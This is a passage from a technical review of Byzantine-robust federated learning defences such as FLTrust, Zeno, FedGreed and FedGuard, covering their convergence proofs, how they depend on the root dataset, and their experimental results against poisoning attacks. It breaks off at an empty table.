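The first term on the right is the initial error, which should shrink each round. The second is a permanent error caused by the small size of the root dataset. In it, α is the step size and Δ₁ is roughly proportional to √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the number of root examples. Quadrupling the root data would roughly halve Δ₁. Neither term contains the number of clients or attackers.

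The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come independently from one distribution, which rules out data skew and therefore the second client in the example above.

There is also a problem with the bound itself. The first term shrinks only if 1 − ρ is below 1, and the theorem defines

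1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL.

Here μ and L are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, so μ/L is at most 1, and Δ₂ is another error term that depends on the size of the root dataset. The proof sets α = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term equal to μ/L. The square root is below 1 by at most μ²/(4L²), which is less than the μ/L that the last term adds, so 1 − ρ is always above 1 and the first term grows. If μ/L is 0.1, the first term grows by at least 9.8% per round, even with perfect root data. Changing the step size does not help, because the same calculation puts 1 − ρ above 1 for every positive α.

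An earlier step in the proof allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by up to twice the gradient's length, plus an error from the root data. With a difference that large, the update can point in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the proof cannot guarantee that the model improves.

A more careful proof might give a stronger guarantee for a limited share of attackers, but no proof of convergence could cover every possible number of them. Suppose every client is malicious and sends an update almost at right angles to the server's. Each update gets a tiny positive score, but FLTrust divides by the total of the scores, so the weights still add up to one and the model takes a full-length step sideways. For the loss ½‖w‖², with perfect root data and the step size from the proof, each such step moves the model about 12% farther from the best solution. The evidence for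 FLTrust is therefore experimental.

### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Besides MNIST-0.1 and MNIST-0.5, they used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients) and Human Activity Recognition, or HAR (smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, each treated as one client). They set the group probability q to 0.5 for every image dataset except MNIST-0.1.

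By default, 20% of clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples. The researchers drew these at random from the combined training data before distributing the rest to clients, so the root dataset's mix of classes reflected that of the whole. The adaptive attack optimised the malicious updates against FLTrust's own formula to push the model as far as possible in the wrong direction. The attacker knew every client's update and the server's.

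The table shows error rates. The last column shows the share of malicious clients at which FLTrust was still about as accurate under the adaptive attack as FedAvg was without an attack.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Share of attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | over 60% |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | over 40% |
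| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | up to 60% |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | up to 40% |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | over 40% |

FLTrust's results were strong at the time. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack, which targets the trimmed mean and the median, raised their errors to 0.72 and 0.75, while FLTrust's error was 0.20. FLTrust also held the success rate of a backdoor attack to 3% or less on all six datasets. Cao and colleagues write that on MNIST-0.5 it tolerated up to 90% malicious clients, including under the adaptive attack. Elsewhere they give "over 40%" for the same dataset, which fits poorly with the 90% claim, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

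On all six datasets, FLTrust had the same error, to two decimal places, under the adaptive attack as under the Trim attack, which was not designed for FLTrust. The adaptive attack starts from the Trim attack's updates and tries to improve them. The matching errors could mean that no improvement was possible or that the search was too weak to find one, which weakens the evidence from the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and other researchers have since run several against FLTrust.

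They also tested the method on MNIST-0.5 with parts removed one at a time. The figures are again error rates, and "scaling" is a backdoor attack that enlarges the malicious updates.

| Version | No attack | Trim | Scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the root dataset alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Server update joins the average with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
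| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A server with trusted data still needs clients because the 100 root examples are enough to judge updates but too few to train a good model, as the first row shows. Rescaling is the step that stops enlarged updates, as the fourth row shows. Stretching short updates as well seems to matter little, since the version that only shortens long ones is at most one percentage point worse.

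Adding the server update to the average raises the error slightly when there is no attack, and raises it to 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues point out that this version gives too much weight to a small root dataset. That accounts for the slight rise but hardly for the error of 0.94, which they do not explain further.

In the third row, keeping negative scores raised the error from 0.05 to 0.28 even without attackers. Some honest clients must therefore have had negative scores, meaning that their updates pointed away from the server's, even though the root dataset was balanced and the skew was moderate. FLTrust avoids damage from these updates by discarding them. On MNIST-0.5 this loses little accuracy, probably because every digit appears in many clients' data, so other clients' updates can supply similar information.

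### When the root dataset has the wrong mixture

A company that collects its own root dataset may not know the right mix of classes. Cao and colleagues simulated this problem by drawing a chosen share of the root examples from one class and the rest equally from the other classes. They call that share the bias probability. At a bias probability of 0.8, a root dataset of 100 digits contains about 80 of one digit and two or three of each of the others.

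Each cell gives FLTrust's error without an attack, then its error under the adaptive attack with 20% malicious clients. In the "balanced" column, the bias is 0.1 for ten-class datasets, 0.125 for CH-MNIST and 0.17 for HAR.

| Dataset | Balanced | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
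| MNIST-0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

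FLTrust tolerates a mild bias on every dataset, but its protection fails abruptly as the bias grows. On MNIST-0.5, the error under attack is 0.08 at a bias of 0.4, 0.13 at 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the model fails at a bias of 0.8 even without an attacker.

Anyone who tested the system would at least notice the failure on CIFAR-10. The failure on CH-MNIST is more worrying. At a bias of 0.6, the error is 0.13 without an attack, only three points above normal, but 0.89 under attack. A company could run FLTrust for months without noticing that its root dataset no longer protects the model.

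A biased root dataset does more harm when clients' data are skewed. MNIST-0.1 and MNIST-0.5 use the same images and network, and differ only in how similar the clients' data are. Without an attack, a bias of 0.8 leaves the error at 0.05 when clients have similar data but raises it to 0.11 when they don't. If the root dataset contains only one digit, the errors are 0.34 and 0.80 respectively. This fits the two-parameter example, because clients with different data also differ in how well their updates agree with a lopsided reference.

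But FLTrust can collapse even without skew among clients. At a bias of 0.6 on MNIST-0.1, the Krum attack, an older one designed against Krum, raised FLTrust's error to 0.89. The adaptive attack reached only 0.12 in the same setting, so it was not the worst attack FLTrust could face, and the second figure in each cell of the table is not a worst case either.

Later papers also found that FLTrust is sensitive to its root dataset. *martFL* (2023), which studies a marketplace where a buyer pays clients for their updates, compared three defences with biased and unbiased root data and found that FLTrust "heavily depends on the root dataset". *XFED* (2026) found that, on the Purchase dataset, more bias in the root data lowered FLTrust's accuracy without attacks and made it more vulnerable to them. *XFED* kept the bias at 0.1 in all its other tests of FLTrust, which is fair to FLTrust but means that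 those tests cannot show how it copes with a realistic root dataset.

These experiments vary only the class proportions. A root dataset can also match the clients' data in class proportions but differ in style, for example if its handwriting is neat and the clients' users write messily. Cao and colleagues did not test that case.

### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

FLTrust gives an honest client with unfamiliar data a weight of zero. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a method called BR-DRAG that keeps every update but pulls it towards the server's. The method first rescales the client update to the server's length, as FLTrust does, and then mixes the two:

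vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) · ḡᵢ + λᵢ · g₀, where λᵢ = c · (1 − cᵢ).

The constant c, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the pull, and cᵢ is the same cosine as before. An update that points in the same direction as the server's is left unchanged. The further an update's direction is from the server's, the more of it the server replaces with its own. The server then takes a plain average of the results.

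With c = 0.5, the value Xiao and colleagues used, the three clients from the earlier example contribute (0.82, 0.54), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.68, −0.64). Their average is (0.667, 0.133), which keeps some of the second direction, but 0.133 is still far below the honest average of 0.8. With three attackers instead of one, the second coordinate becomes −0.18, compared with −0.37 for FLTrust.

At this setting, every corrected update has a component in the server update's direction that is at least half as long as the server update. If an attacker sends the exact opposite of the server update, the correction turns it into the server update. This makes it hard for attackers to push the model backwards. It also gives the root dataset more influence over the model than FLTrust does, because the server update g₀ now enters the average directly.

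Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and split the data using Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 and 0.5. When 30% of clients were malicious and flipped the signs of their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points in two CIFAR-10 tests. It still learned when 60% of clients were malicious, whether they sent noise, flipped signs or trained on wrong labels.

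BR-DRAG lost accuracy when three classes were removed entirely from the root dataset, as expected, because the server update no longer reflected those classes. It still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root dataset. This is the most direct evidence so far that a defence can still work when the root dataset is missing classes.

The size of the root dataset limits how much the comparison proves. The dataset had 3,000 examples, more than twice the average client's share of CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues describe this size as typical of earlier work and cite FLTrust, but it is 30 times FLTrust's default.

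The rule compared with BR-DRAG is also not quite FLTrust. It replaces each client update with a copy of the server's direction, multiplied by the cosine and by the client update's original length. This discards everything a client has learned in other directions and lets an attacker gain influence by sending a long update. FLTrust does neither. Another test used a closer version, which kept the client's direction and rescaled the update's length but did not divide by the total score, so its steps were shorter than FLTrust's. BR-DRAG won that comparison too. Its advantage may well be real, but the size of that advantage over the original FLTrust is unknown.

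BR-DRAG has a convergence theorem that, unlike FLTrust's, allows skewed data and does not require a convex loss. It assumes that honest updates agree with the server's on average, so a sufficiently biased root dataset would violate this assumption. The theorem also restricts c in ways that depend on the share of attackers and the direction of their updates, neither of which the server knows. In the simpler of the theorem's two cases, c can stay within its permitted range only if the attackers' average cosine is zero or negative. This excludes the attacker in the example, whose cosine is 0.6.

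### One reference for each group, or for each client

If no single root dataset can represent all clients, the server could use several. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides the clients into groups with similar data and gives each group its own root dataset. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within each group, and the central server combines the groups' results by plain averaging or by a method designed for skewed data. The paper's example is a keyboard app whose users in Wisconsin write much like one another but differently from users in Alabama.

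Rassou and Gonzalez used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and formed ten groups of ten clients. Each group had a different dominant class, and its root dataset was drawn with the same imbalance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FoggyTrust did better than FLTrust in some tests and worse in others, by small margins that they attribute partly to noise. On CIFAR-10, FoggyTrust did better in every setting except label flipping, and its accuracy under the Krum and Trim attacks was more than 50% higher than FLTrust's in relative terms.

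They could not reproduce the high CIFAR-10 accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust, although they started from code that one of its authors published. They suspect that the original experiments used undisclosed initial weights for the network or an unreported step in preparing the images. The original figure of 0.20 under attack may therefore depend on details that other researchers do not have.

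Rassou and Gonzalez's test on wildlife photographs is more realistic, because the skew comes from where the data originated. Three groups of ten clients held camera-trap pictures from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.430, while the grouped version's fell only from 0.646 to 0.603. But plain averaging, which has no defence, did best in all three settings, including both attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez find this counter-intuitive and do not explain it. Training lasted only 200 rounds, which may have been too short for the attacks to do much damage, so the result is weak evidence about which method is safer over longer training.

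Grouping clients multiplies the trusted data that someone has to collect. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 root examples among the ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%. The server also has to identify which clients belong together. Rassou and Gonzalez assigned clients to groups by dominant class, which a real server cannot observe, although location or language might serve as a rough guide.

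*Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) goes further with DiverseFL, a method that gives every client its own reference. Before training, each client picks a small sample with the same class proportions as its full data and sends it to a secure enclave, a protected part of the server's hardware that the server's administrator cannot read. In each round, the enclave trains on each client's sample and checks whether the client's real update resembles the result.

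An honest client with unusual data then has an equally unusual reference. In the earlier example, the enclave would compute a reference close to (0, 1) for the second client and accept its update. This works well against a client that sends a fair sample and later turns malicious or malfunctions. But each client supplies its own sample, so the reference loses some of the independence that made the root dataset useful. A client that puts the same wrong labels in its sample and its training data would match its own reference, unless the server can check the sample in some other way.

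### Should the server hold data at all?

Some researchers object that a root dataset defeats the purpose of federated learning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, argue that such a dataset is difficult to build because privacy and regulation prevent the server from obtaining samples from the clients' devices. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) objects on practical grounds that a clean root dataset is hard to get in a large distributed system.

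Cao and colleagues had answered the privacy objection in advance. The server makes its own root dataset instead of taking it from clients. Their example is Google, which asked its employees to type on its Android keyboard to create data for next-word prediction. For digit recognition, a company could pay people to label a hundred images. Xiao and colleagues also stress that a root dataset is not a central collection of clients' private data, and suggest using an institution's existing data or samples from people who have consented.

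*Federated Art Chase* (2026) adds a case in which the data cost almost nothing. A provider first trains a model on clean data and then lets clients adapt its final layer through federated learning. The provider can keep some of the original data as a root dataset, and the experiment kept 100 images for each of ten classes. (It also closes a small gap in FLTrust, whose formula divides by zero if no client has a positive score. In that case the server applies its own update.)

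This reply is convincing on privacy but weaker on skew. Google's employees do not write like Android users in general, and a company that adapts a model on clients' data usually does so because the original data lacked something. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues sampled a balanced root dataset from the clients' combined data. A real server cannot see that data, so it can neither sample from it nor easily measure how far its own root dataset differs from it. A balanced set is easy to guess for some tasks, such as recognising ten digits, but not for rare diseases or a language with many dialects.

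Several proposals try to do without data that the server has collected for the task:

| Source of the reference | Proposed in | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A third party's root dataset | Zhang, Yu and colleagues | An honest partner with suitable data |
| Artificial data, or data from elsewhere | *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* | Enough resemblance to the clients' data |
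| Artificial data reconstructed from past models | *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* | Reliable early rounds |
| A client known to be honest | *H+* | Certainty about at least one client |

In the scheme of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the server forwards every client update to a partner organisation, which compares it with an update computed from its own root dataset and returns a score. The server never handles the root dataset, but the scheme still needs a partner that has a suitable one, and both organisations must be honest. The partner also sees every client's update, which carries some information about that client's data.

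The scheme adds two measures against false alarms. First, honest clients train with a correction that keeps their updates closer together. Attackers can ignore the correction, but when honest updates are more similar, a malicious update has less room to differ from them undetected. Second, the partner compares only the parameters it judges most important. In spaces with very many dimensions, the distances between vectors become relatively similar, which makes it harder to tell a malicious update from an honest one by distance or angle.

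*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) accepts from the start that the server's data will match the clients' data poorly. When clients had handwritten characters, the server had artificial ones that showed each letter in only one case, although many of the clients' classes mixed capitals and small letters. When clients had CIFAR-10 photographs, the server used pictures from another collection, STL-10. The researchers deliberately did not improve this data. The server filters updates by their angle or by their effect on the loss, and it also trains the shared model on its own data.

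*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) needs no outside data. The server records the shared model over the first rounds of training, then searches for artificial examples that would train the model from one recorded round into the model from a later one. Examples that do this should resemble the clients' combined data, including classes that the server would not have thought to collect. In principle this solves the problem of the wrong mixture. But the recorded models depend on client updates, so attackers who are active from the first round could influence the data that the server later uses to judge them.

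*H+* (2025) considers a server that either holds clean data or knows at least one honest client. A hospital network, for example, might know that its main hospital is honest. Such a client is a good substitute for a root dataset when the clients' data are similar, but it can be a badly biased one when the data are skewed. If the known client in the two-parameter example sends (0, 1), FLTrust's formula rejects the attacker, whose update now has a cosine of −0.8, and gives the other honest client a score of 0.6. If the known client sends (0.8, 0.6), the formula also rejects the attacker and gives the client with the missing classes a score of 0.6. Either choice works better than the server's own update of (1, 0), but only because both honest clients happen to move the second parameter the same way. A known client whose data had nothing in common with the others' would give all of them a score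 near zero.

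## Can the server test what each update does instead of where it points?

A server with a root dataset can apply a client's update to a copy of the model and measure how the changed model performs on that data. An update that lowers the loss is probably useful, whatever its direction. The server can rank updates by their effect on the loss, regardless of how many clients sent similar ones.

### Zeno's score

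Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, built an aggregation rule on this idea. Once all updates have arrived, the server draws a few examples and gives each client the score

scoreᵢ = L(w) − L(w + γgᵢ) − ρ‖gᵢ‖².

Here L is the average loss on those examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss. The last term penalises long updates, because a short harmful update does less damage and honest updates cancel it more easily. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

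If the server discards the b lowest-scoring updates, and b is at least the number of Byzantine clients, it keeps no more updates than there are honest clients. An attacker can displace an honest client only by scoring higher, so the best update kept scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second best at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. This holds even with a single honest client, but the server must know an upper limit on the number of attackers. With one honest client among 20, it would have to set b to 19 and keep one update.

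For short updates, testing whether an update lowers the server's loss differs little from FLTrust's comparison of directions. The fall in loss is roughly the inner product of the update and the server's own downhill direction, which is positive exactly when the cosine between them is positive. The two tests can disagree on longer updates, which can start downhill but overshoot far enough to raise the loss.

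Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which eight or 12 were faulty. Their method, Zeno, had the server score updates on only four examples per round. When 12 clients sent updates with reversed signs, training diverged with the average, the median and Krum, but the network still learned with Zeno. Zeno also beat them when clients held different data and the faulty ones trained on wrong labels. In that test, however, the server had the whole training dataset, which a federated server does not have. The setup was that of volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own data.

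Their convergence theorem allows non-convex losses. It assumes a smooth loss, honest updates of bounded variance, and scoring examples that represent the overall data. When clients have different data, the theorem leaves a permanent error that includes the term 4bG/m, where m is the number of clients and G bounds the average squared length of an honest gradient. The theorem bounds the squared length of the overall gradient, which can never exceed G even without the theorem. Once b reaches a quarter of the clients, the term 4bG/m is at least G, so the theorem guarantees nothing on skewed data.

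Xie and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that one scoring example per round is enough, which is wrong. Suppose the model is a single number w, half of all data points are 1 and half are −1, and the loss on a point z is ½(w − z)². The best model is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. An attacker sends an update that moves the model from 0 to 1, which raises the average loss to 1. If the server draws a 1 as its scoring example, the loss on that example falls to zero, and the update gets the highest score unless the size penalty is large. The proof doesn't account for the bias from using the same examples to choose an update and to estimate how much it helps. Using more examples reduces this bias, and four were enough against the simple attacks in the experiments.

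Two later methods do not need b. *Zeno++* (2019), by the same researchers, handles updates that arrive one at a time, so the server cannot rank them and instead accepts any update whose estimated effect on the loss passes a fixed threshold. The server makes this estimate from its own gradient, which makes the method even closer to a test of direction. *Bant* (2025) weights each update by how much it lowers the loss and gives zero weight to any that raises it. It also adds momentum, because a noisy honest update can raise the loss by chance.

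### Leaving out one client at a time

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) test each client's update by running the server's aggregation rule with and without it and comparing the resulting models on a small root dataset. The server removes the c updates that do the most harm, where c is an assumed limit on the number of attackers, and aggregates the rest. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) measures harm by the share of wrong answers, and loss-based rejection (LFR) measures it by the loss.

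The table gives error rates for both tests on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 root examples. The last column shows the result when the server removes every client that either test rejects.

| Rule and attack | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, attack on Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean, attack on trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
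| Median, attack on trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median, attack on Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

LFR completely undoes the attack on the trimmed mean. ERR does worse, probably because the error rate on 100 examples changes in steps of one percentage point, and one update among 100 will often not change it.

Neither test protects Krum. Leaving out one client at a time works poorly against attackers who send similar updates, because when the server removes one of them, Krum can choose another. In the last row, rejection makes the result worse. Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the removal of honest clients. They also warn that both methods slow the model's adaptation to new data, which can look malicious.

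### When an honest client scores worse than an attacker

Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ for common classes and w₂ for rare ones. Both start at 0 and should end at 1. Common classes make up 90% of all data, and the root dataset has the same proportions, so its loss is

L = 0.9(1 − w₁)² + 0.1(1 − w₂)²,

which is 1 at the start. Four clients send updates:

| Client | Update | Loss after the update |
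|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients with common classes | (0.8, 0) each | 0.136 |
| Honest client with rare classes | (0, 0.8) | 0.904 |
| Mild attacker | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.772 |

The attacker's update makes the model worse on the rare classes but slightly better on the common ones, so it scores better than the update from the honest client with rare classes. Zeno's size penalty would widen the gap, because the attacker's update is also shorter. If Zeno drops one update, it drops that honest client's, and the result is (0.6, −0.13), compared with (0.53, 0.27) for the average of the honest updates. Without the momentum, *Bant*'s weights give the attacker more than twice the influence of the client with rare classes, and the result is (0.70, −0.01).

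LFR does better here. The plain average of all four updates has a loss of 0.353. Leaving out the honest client with rare classes lowers the loss to 0.272, and leaving out the attacker instead lowers it to 0.250, so the server removes the attacker. Because LFR tests updates in combination, an update gets some credit for supplying what the others lack. But the loss falls in both cases, so a server that expected two attackers would remove the honest client as well.

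FLTrust performs poorly when the root dataset has the wrong mixture of classes. In this example the mixture is right, but the honest client still scores badly because its classes are rare. If the root dataset had equal amounts of common and rare data, each honest client would have a loss of 0.52 and the attacker 1.3, which would correct the ranking. To build such a dataset, the server has to know which classes are rare and have examples of them.

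### Letting the losses decide how many updates to keep

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that does not require knowing the number of attackers. In each round, the server computes the loss of every client's model on its root dataset. It then uses the 2-means algorithm, starting from the lowest and highest losses, to split the models into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster, and averages those in the low-loss cluster. The researchers claim that this requires only two honest participants, the server and one client.

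The paper's argument for the claim covers a simpler rule that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the root dataset, so the chosen model does at least as well on that dataset as any honest client's. If the loss on the root dataset never differs from the true loss by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the average for the honest clients' models. The paper mentions convergence bounds for convex and non-convex losses but omits the proofs.

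The argument does not apply when the server averages a whole cluster, because the cluster can contain attackers. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.5, four malicious ones a loss of 2, and a fifth malicious one a loss of 50. The algorithm puts the model with a loss of 50 in its own cluster and the other nine together, so the server averages four malicious models with the honest ones. The method also splits the clients when all of them are honest. If their losses differ at all, it discards at least one honest client's update, and on skewed data that would often be a client with rare classes.

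The experiments used ten clients, five of them malicious, and a root dataset of 4,000 or 5,000 examples from the test set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0% without an attack and, with clustering, at least 64.9% under label flipping, sign flipping or random noise. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, no attack lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to between 2% and 38%. Multi-Krum, which had the advantage of being given the number of attackers, did about as well as clustering except under label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where its accuracy dropped to 50% and 43%. All clients had similar data, and Kritharakis and colleagues left skewed data to future work.

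*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tests another method on skewed data. The server ranks the clients' models by their loss on the root dataset and starts with the best. It then adds models to the average one at a time, in rank order, until the next one would not lower the average's loss. The final average therefore has no higher loss on the root dataset than any single client's model, including those from honest clients.

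FedGreed needs at least one honest client per round but no estimate of the number of attackers. In the four-client example, it starts with one of the two clients that hold common classes, gains nothing from adding the other, and stops at (0.8, 0). Clustering gives the same result, and both methods exclude the honest client with rare classes along with the attacker.

The researchers again used ten clients, with half of the test set (5,000 images) as the root dataset. In the tenth of 50 rounds, three, five or eight clients turned malicious and either flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. The table shows FedGreed's average accuracy from that round on, in per cent, with mild skew (α = 1) and strong skew (α = 0.1).

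| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, 3 / 5 / 8 attackers | Noise, 3 / 5 / 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild skew | 98.3 | 97.9 / 97.9 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 97.9 / 96.9 |
| MNIST, strong skew | 97.7 | 95.8 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 95.5 / 93.6 / 14.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mild skew | 88.7 | 87.3 / 86.6 / 82.7 | 87.7 / 87.2 / 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, strong skew | 82.8 | 77.8 / 72.4 / 52.3 | 19.4 / 11.7 / 11.3 |
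| CIFAR-10, mild skew | 64.7 | 63.2 / 61.6 / 52.5 | 63.4 / 61.6 / 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10, strong skew | 50.5 | 43.5 / 37.6 / 17.4 | 10.2 / 10.1 / 10.2 |

With mild skew, FedGreed works well even when eight of ten clients are malicious, apart from a large drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. With strong skew, noise pushes accuracy below 20% in seven of nine cases. Kritharakis and colleagues call this a rare vulnerability, which understates how often it occurred. On Fashion-MNIST with strong skew and three noisy clients, FedGreed's loss test kept only 19.4% accuracy, while Multi-Krum, which selects updates from the densest group, kept 79.8%.

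They attribute this to the guarantee, which compares FedGreed only with single honest clients. When data are very skewed, even the best single client may make almost no progress on the root dataset, and its update can resemble noise. An attacker can then outperform that client by making only slight progress on the same dataset.

The choice of loss may add to the problem. These experiments most likely used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A useless model that gives each of ten classes an equal chance has a loss of 2.3. If an honest client holds only two of the classes, its model may give the right answer a probability of one in a thousand on the other eight, which would make its loss worse, at about 5.5.

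### Combining the filter with training on the server

FedGreed uses its root dataset only to judge. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, whose server holds 900 poorly matched examples, also trains the shared model on them. Each round has four steps:

1. The server scores the updates by their estimated effect on its own loss, with a penalty for size as in Zeno, and discards the lower half.
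2. It takes the geometric median of the rest.
3. It shortens the result if it is too long.
4. It trains the model on its own examples for two passes, with a weight γ that controls how much they count.

The filter is meant to restore the honest majority that the geometric median needs, and it has to be fairly accurate to do so. In the experiments, 20 clients took part in each round. If 60% of clients are malicious, an average round has 12 attackers and eight honest clients. The server discards ten updates, so at least six of the eight honest updates must survive to form a majority of the remaining ten.

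The researchers used EMNIST (handwritten characters) and CIFAR-10. Half of the attackers flipped signs and the other half flipped labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 60% malicious clients, and γ = 0.1 for methods in which the server trains. The "no attack" column shows the accuracy of the geometric median without filtering or server training.

| Dataset and α | No attack | Neither | Server training only | Filter only | Both |
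|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 0.1 | 85.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 77.3 |
| EMNIST, 0.3 | 85.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 71.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 73.8 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 52.9 |

The two parts work only in combination, and even then accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far from full. Training on the server's data alone gave at most about 22%, so the clients must have contributed to these results. A plausible explanation is that some rounds still have a malicious majority after filtering, and the server's training repairs part of the damage before the next round.

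The filter can reduce accuracy when there are fewer attackers. With 30% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.1, the filter alone lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 52.0%. The geometric median can tolerate 30% malicious clients without the filter, which also discards honest updates. Adding server training to the filter raised accuracy to 64.7%.

Accuracy can depend heavily on γ, although the researchers say it should not be difficult to tune. On EMNIST with α = 0.3 and 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 20.7% at γ = 0.05, 74.7% at 0.1 and 79.9% at 0.2. The researchers also tried a filter that rejects every update pointing away from the server's downhill direction. At some values of γ, training stopped because the model settled where the server's own loss was low and the filter then rejected every client. Accuracy on EMNIST fell as low as 61% even without an attacker. The loss-based filter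 avoids this problem because it always keeps half of the updates. The method has no convergence theorem yet.

### FedGuard's shared mini-batch

The loss tests penalise honest clients for data they do not have. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving every client the same examples to learn. The server picks a tiny seed dataset, and each client adds many copies of it to its own training data. An honest client's model should then be very confident about these examples, even if the rest of its data are unusual.

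FedGuard is based on membership inference, a privacy attack that uses a model's confidence about an example to guess whether the model was trained on it. Noise or tampering tends to erase this confidence, so FedGuard treats its loss as a sign of a malicious client.

Before federated training starts, the server trains 100 "shadow" models on the copied seed data. Some imitate honest clients, and others imitate known attacks. The server picks one honest shadow model at random as a reference. It then compares every other shadow model with the reference on the seed data, measuring the mean squared difference across all class probabilities and the mean absolute difference in the probability of the correct class. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns to separate honest from malicious models by these two numbers.

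During training, the server computes the same two numbers for each client's model and averages only the models that the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts none, the server uses the model with the smallest squared difference, even though that model may well be malicious.

In the main test, 27 of 30 clients were malicious. Together they used seven attacks in every round: label flipping, a backdoor, sign flipping, random parameters, flipped bits, added noise and shrunken parameters. The skewed version used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, which made the data far more skewed than in the other experiments. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with similar data across clients and then with skewed data. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic sign images.

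| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedGuard | LFR | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
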